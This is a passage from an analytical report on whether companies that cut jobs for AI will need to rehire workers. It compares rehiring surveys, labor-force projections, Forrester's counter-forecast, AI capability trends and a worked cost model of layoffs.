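| Orgvue, 2026 | Organizations that cut jobs expecting AI savings | 32% later rehired staff | Either |
| Careerminds, 2026 | Organizations with AI-led layoffs | 35.6% restored more than half of the jobs | Mostly refilling |
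| SHL, 2026 | Employed adults in the US and UK | 16% said AI replaced them and the employer asked them back | Invitations to return |
| Visier, 2018–2024 | People laid off for any reason | 5.3% returned within 15 months | Rehiring |

Richardson reports in *Boomerang hiring makes a comeback* that returning employees made up 35% of new hires in March 2025, according to data from the payroll company ADP. This figure can't show what share of laid-off people returned, because it is a share of people hired and includes everyone who left an employer's payroll and came back, whatever the reason.

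All of these firms except ADP were promoting services that help companies hire, assess or plan their workforces, which gave them a reason to publicize layoffs that went wrong. Even so, the evidence makes it plausible that employers will need to refill 30% of the jobs they cut because of AI, though it gives little reason to think they will rehire 30% of the people they laid off.

According to SmarterArticles, Paulman told Computerworld that Gartner's expected rehiring rate of 30% is an average for organizations of all sizes and that the rate for large enterprises is closer to 40%. If large enterprises accounted for half of the layoffs, the rate for smaller organizations would have to be about 20%. Paulman also said that more than half of Gartner's enterprise clients had a savings target to meet through AI, which could lead them to cut jobs before checking that the AI works.

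### Whether workers will be scarce

Gartner describes labor force growth as "flat or declining worldwide", which could mean that the number of workers has stopped growing or that it is growing more slowly. Worldwide, growth has slowed but not stopped. The International Labour Organization estimates the global labor force at more than 3.6 billion, and it grows by tens of millions of people a year. In 2024, the United Nations projected that the world's population would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, with most of the growth in poorer countries.

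The claim fits rich countries better. The OECD's 2025 *Employment Outlook* projected that the working-age population of OECD countries, most of which are rich, would fall by 8% between 2023 and 2060. Spread evenly, that is about 0.2% a year, or well under 1% between 2026 and 2029. The decline will affect companies in Japan or Italy sooner than those in the United States, but population aging alone is unlikely to make rehiring much more expensive by Gartner's deadline.

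The state of the economy will matter more over three years, and the signs from the US labor market were mixed in mid-2026. Scheid (2026) reported that unemployment was at its lowest in a year and layoffs were below pre-pandemic levels, but that hiring had slowed. Gartner's *Jobs Numbers Show High-Demand Capabilities for 2027 Won’t Scale Through Hiring Alone* said the market was cooling, with 57,000 jobs added in June, half as many as economists had expected. Companies can usually find staff more easily in a cooling market.

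Particular skills can remain scarce in such a market. In Robert Half data that Fortune (2026) reported in August, nearly half of US employers had canceled projects because of a skills gap, and 56% planned to bring in contract workers, partly for specialized skills in short supply. A company may therefore pay heavily to replace laid-off engineers who knew its products, but have plenty of applicants to replace laid-off workers who answered routine queries.

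AI layoffs should make workers a little less scarce, since the people laid off will look for other jobs. The effect is small so far. The 142,393 job cuts that US employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 amount to less than 0.1% of the country's labor force. But if AI starts replacing workers in large numbers, it will reduce the scarcity that Gartner expects.

### Higher pay or cheaper replacements

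Forrester, one of Gartner's main competitors, agrees that many layoffs will be reversed but disagrees about what rehiring will cost. In its 2026 outlook, quoted by Human Resources Director, it predicted that employers would quietly undo half of the layoffs they blamed on AI, but would move the jobs abroad or pay less for them.

Forrester is describing refilling, because a job that moves to another country nearly always goes to somebody else. Its forecast also fits the population figures, since the world's labor force is growing fastest where wages are low. A company that can move work abroad can therefore avoid much of the labor shortage at home.

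Gartner's forecast of higher costs makes more sense for companies that need particular people. In SHL's survey, 51% of those asked to return wanted a substantial pay increase, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 40% wanted to know how the company would use AI in their role. Only 8% ruled out returning, although Beaumont told Bussewitz that many people don't want to go back to a company that laid them off. These figures also call for caution because SHL's total is doubtful, but workers who know that their employer tried and failed to do without them are in a strong position to negotiate.

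The invoice clerk who knew which supplier sent too few pumps could therefore ask for more than her old salary. The company might give the laid-off support workers' jobs to a contractor abroad. If AI-related layoffs mostly affect people whose work others can learn quickly, Forrester is more likely to be right about pay.

Forrester also says that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI, according to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026). A 2025 Orgvue survey of more than 1,000 business leaders found the same percentage, but only among the 39% who had cut jobs because of AI, according to Canadian HR Reporter. The leaders who thought the cuts were the wrong decision were therefore about 21% of all those surveyed. Some of them may have regretted how they handled the layoffs without needing the people back.

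### Whether AI will do the work by then

The most serious objection to Gartner's prediction is that AI may become able to do the work before 2029. Klarna's chatbot and Commonwealth Bank's voice bot date from 2025 or earlier, and Ford began assembling its engineers around 2023. The failures of those systems are weak evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2028.

AI's abilities have been changing much faster than that. In April 2026, a model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, although nobody was actively defending it. Customer service is different from hacking, but these results show how quickly AI can go from being unable to do a task to doing it routinely.

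Some forecasters expect much more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. The update's contributors put the chance at between 35% and 65% that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, a company short of staff in 2027 might only need to wait for a better model.

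Gartner could reply that companies take years to make use of what AI can already do. Only 27% of technology leaders told Robert Half that their organizations had deeply integrated AI into their business processes. Far fewer of McKinsey's respondents reported AI-related workforce cuts than had expected them. Access to useful AI tools is also uneven. Fortune (2026) reported on a Great Place to Work survey of nearly 4,000 workers in 25 countries. In it, 82% of executives, but only 38% of employees without management duties, said their company gave them AI tools that helped them do their job better.

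Cost can also slow adoption. TechSpot reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and then capped monthly spending per employee. Even the companies that build AI still need people to work with it. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

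But this reply is weakest for the companies in Gartner's prediction, because they have already replaced workers with AI. They have connected it to their records and written its instructions, so switching to a better model should usually be easier than introducing AI was. Delays will last longer where customers insist on talking to a person, where the law requires human review, or where the AI lacks information that nobody wrote down.

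More than half of the human resources leaders in the Careerminds survey said they had rehired for eliminated jobs within six months. Rehiring in 2026 would still count toward the prediction, even if a better AI model led the company to lay the same people off again in 2028.

Suppose 200,000 people lose their jobs to AI by the end of 2026, and employers need to replace 30% of them, or 60,000. Another 300,000 lose their jobs in 2027 and 2028, but AI has improved so much that employers need to replace only 10% of them, or 30,000. In total, employers need to replace 90,000 of the 500,000, or 18%. Gartner's percentage would then be too high because AI had improved, even though the number of people employers needed back had risen by half.

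The prediction is therefore more plausible for the layoffs of 2025 and 2026 than for later ones. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace and companies lay off more people because of it, the later layoffs will make up most of the total, and 30% will probably be too high.

### What rehiring would cost

Suppose a company cuts 100 jobs that pay $80,000 each, which saves $8 million a year in wages. A year later it needs 30 people back and pays them 20% more, or $96,000 each. Their wages come to $2.88 million, so the company still saves $5.12 million a year.

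But it has other expenses. The table assumes that the AI system costs $1.5 million a year, that each laid-off worker receives half a year's pay in severance, and that finding and training each new worker costs $24,000. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | 8.00 | 5.12 | 5.12 | 18.24 |
| AI system | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −4.50 |
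| Severance | −4.00 | 0 | 0 | −4.00 |
| Hiring and training | 0 | −0.72 | 0 | −0.72 |
| **Left before lost output** | **2.50** | **2.90** | **3.62** | **9.02** |

The company is $9 million better off after three years, before counting the mistakes, lost customers and delayed work that come from having fewer people. Those would have to cost about $3 million a year to cancel the gain. As with the support team, the layoffs could save money even if Gartner is right.

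Even at Paulman's 40% rehiring rate for large enterprises, the company would save $4.16 million a year in wages. It would have to hire back 83 people at the higher salary before the savings disappeared. Under Forrester's forecast, half of the jobs would come back at 30% below the old salary, and the company would save $5.2 million a year, almost the same as under Gartner's forecast.

Some surveys suggest that real companies do worse than this one. The Washington Times (2026) reported that one in three employers in the Careerminds survey spent more on restaffing than they had saved. Axios cites Orgvue data showing that companies spend $1.27 for every $1 they save through layoffs, including severance, unemployment insurance and other often overlooked costs. But severance is a one-time cost, while the wage savings continue. If Orgvue compared all the costs with only one year's savings, a company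 could lose money in the first year and recover it in the second.

Lost output is the hardest cost to estimate, and it can be much larger than the wages. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said lower warranty and recall costs were helping the company by "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. If the 350 engineers cost $200,000 each, Ford pays $70 million a year for them. If they accounted for only half of a $200 million saving, they would still save Ford $100 million.
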